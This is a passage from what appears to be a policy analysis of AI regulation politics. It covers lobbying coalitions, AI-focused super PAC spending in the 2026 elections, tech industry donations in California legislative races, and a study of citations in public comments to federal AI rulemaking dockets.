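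The guide also advises employers to join state lobbying coalitions, because business opposition to AI rules had been "very successful thus far", even in California. Employers and vendors can lobby together even though each wants the other to carry more of the liability in their contracts, because both would usually prefer a bill that creates less of it. This helps explain why employers lobbying in Sacramento spent more effort opposing AB 1018 than trying to shift its duties to their suppliers.

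The association complained that California's civil rights regulations could impose liability on both an employer that used a product without modifying it and a developer that had no control over its customers. It expected little help from Congress and called preemption a "non-starter".

Advocacy that features AI users is sometimes funded by others. American Edge's advertisements for the moratorium featured manufacturers who described how AI was helping them, including one who warned against letting China "get the upper hand". The manufacturers may have been sincere, but the advertisements are evidence of what Meta was willing to fund and provide little evidence of what manufacturers in general wanted.

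### Unusual alliances

Disputes over AI have put some unlikely groups on the same side. More than 140 civil society groups opposed the 2025 moratorium, as did the House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They only had to agree that states should keep their powers, not on how states should use them. It is easier to form such a coalition to oppose a bill than to hold it together in support of one.

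Vendors and civil rights groups both wanted impact assessments in 2023, but they were not quite allies because they disagreed about which tools the law should cover. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists likewise support the same general demand but disagree once someone has to write the details.

Hospitals and schools had a more practical reason to side with consumer advocates in Colorado, because the liability section let them share damages with their vendors. But they had also won exemptions and simpler procedures, so their support for the whole bill doesn't prove that they cared about vendor liability.

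Anthropic's partnership with safety groups has gone furthest. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which two safety groups had helped sponsor, and has given large sums to an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules. Safety advocates disagree about whether such partnerships are wise. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate between those who want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI and those who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. Anthropic is a natural partner for the second group but an awkward one for the first.

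### The rival election committees

Both sides of the frontier dispute formed super PACs for the 2026 elections. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The table draws mainly on Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute.

| Network | Main donors | Aim | Record in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides the states | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won safe seats and one Florida race |
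| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers, to its super PACs | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they targeted lost |
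| Meta's groups | Meta, $65 million | Fewer state AI rules | Worked in state races |

Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, but he gave as an individual, and OpenAI's public support for the Illinois law fits poorly with the network's aims. Anthropic gave as a company and, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. The condition limits what the gift can fund directly, but the nonprofit could use the gift for its other work and free other donors' money for elections.

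Estimates of AI-related campaign money vary with what they count. Gage gives $72.3 million of direct spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November. Of this, $27.9 million came from committees that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from those that favour stricter rules or oppose the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a figure of more than $180 million, but this covers contributions from developers, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, which kept some of the money or spent it on other things. The Campaign Legal Center wants stricter limits on such money.

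By Sledge's count, the two main networks spent $21.3 million, or 42% of all their primary spending, for and against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. Leading the Future's side paid for the attacks, and Public First, which supported Bores, outspent it by nearly two to one. Bores was the legislator Leading the Future most wanted to defeat. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views on the group's main issue.

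The committees were much more cautious afterwards. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In those races, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whom it backed with $4.8 million according to Stan. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now sit in Congress.

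Partisanship explains most of the results at least as well as the idea that voters rewarded support for regulation. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Public First's candidates did well if they were Democrats and badly if they were Republicans. All 11 targets of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost, but they were only ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that more voters said the same of corruption and the cost of living, and consider AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

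The advertisements make it even harder to treat the election results as a verdict on AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who responded to either message were not deciding whether federal AI rules should be a floor or a ceiling for state laws.

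Money may have counted for more in state races. Meta used one group for Republicans and another for Democrats (*Meta Launches $65 Million Campaign Blitz to Reshape State AI Regulation*). In California, technology interests made at least 20% of contributions to outside groups in legislative races, according to Johnson and Kimelman (2026) in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*. A donor can give a candidate only $5,900 per election, but outside groups have no limit. Wolffe (2026), in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*, puts the industry's spending at $50 million or more and counts nine winning Democrats with business support.

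Most of the victories came in safe Democratic districts, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). Donors cannot change which party wins such a district, but they can help one kind of Democrat defeat another. This matters because Democrats control the legislature and disagree about AI. It is unclear whether the nine will vote against the next version of AB 1018. They may feel indebted to the industry, or the industry may have chosen them because they already agreed with it.

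### Did vendors and users pay?

None of the large donors to the federal committees is an enterprise vendor, hospital, bank, school or retailer. The filings may include smaller contributions from such organizations, but frontier developers, their executives and their investors supplied the money that made the committees influential. Teachers' unions helped fund Guardrails Alliance, but they represent school employees, not the districts that buy AI tools.

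In California the answer is less clear. Google and Meta gave to the largest outside groups, and Google both trains models and sells software to businesses. Uber, another big donor, uses software to manage its drivers, so rules on automated decisions might cover it as a deployer. But its donations could instead be explained by older disputes with California over drivers' employment status and insurance.

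Technology donors did not all share the same interests either. Chris Larsen, a founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, was among the biggest donors to outside groups in California's legislative races. Gage lists Larsen's national committee, You Can Push Back, as an ally of Public First.

Vendors had little to gain from the congressional races, because the leading federal bills would leave state hiring laws alone. Vendors also sell to customers of both parties, some of whom might object to a vendor's name on an attack advertisement. Any one company could also let others pay, since a friendlier legislature benefits every vendor, including those that didn't contribute.

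### What 2,664 public comments contain

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments submitted to federal agencies in 40 AI-related dockets, the public files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. The researchers collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, mass mailings and other unsuitable files. They used a language model to extract the citations from each remaining comment. The researchers tested the model on documents they had labelled by hand, and its F1 scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.86. F1 accounts for both missed and false citations, and a perfect score is 1.

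The study also compared types of commenter, adjusting for length because longer comments cite more. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Comments of the same length from trade associations had about seven, and those from civil society groups and universities had more than nine. Businesses relied heavily on websites. Their expected number of citations was 83% lower for research articles than for websites, and 94% lower for legal sources than for websites.

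Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, and government sources at more than twice the rate, but the two groups did not differ reliably in their use of research. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms may describe their experience while associations make the legal case. This seems right for a group like CCIA, which argued in 2024 that the Commerce Department might lack authority for its cloud rule.

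More than half of the organisations that commented cited their own work at least once, but only 38 produced 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included civil society groups, businesses, universities and trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through superior information. The counts support a narrower conclusion, that businesses do not overwhelm agencies with footnotes. A company's advantage may instead be what it knows about its own product, which it can assert without citing a source and outsiders cannot check. The study also did not examine what the websites contained, so it could count a company's technical report and a news story the same way.

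The larger problem for comparing companies across the supply chain is that the study puts 709 comments into one "business/industry" category, which could include OpenAI, Workday and a bank. If vendors supported their requests for assessments with research and frontier developers relied on assertion, the average would hide the difference. The researchers have the commenters' names, so somebody could sort the same comments by role.

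### From requests to influence

Evidence of what companies said is much easier to find than evidence that it changed a rule. Tran and colleagues could not test for influence because many of the 40 dockets have not produced a regulation. The older research they review is mixed: early studies of federal rulemaking found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, while Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors later found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses get more of what they want. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups only to reject their advice, possibly to protect the rule in court.

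These studies cover rules on many subjects, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect on AI. Comments may also be the wrong place to look for industry influence. Tran and colleagues believe that industry has a much greater advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media, where it does not have to put its evidence in a public file. Lobbying disclosures cover part of that activity, but totals such as Meta's record spending in California in 2025, which Johnson and Kimelman note, show effort better than results.

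Regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve themselves at the public's expense, is even harder to prove. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned that a match between a rule and a group's wishes is not enough. For example, CCIA objected to much of Commerce's two proposals from 2024, and neither appears to have become final. But President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting rule, and he might well have done so if CCIA had never written. Comparing only the comments with the outcome could therefore overstate CCIA's influence.
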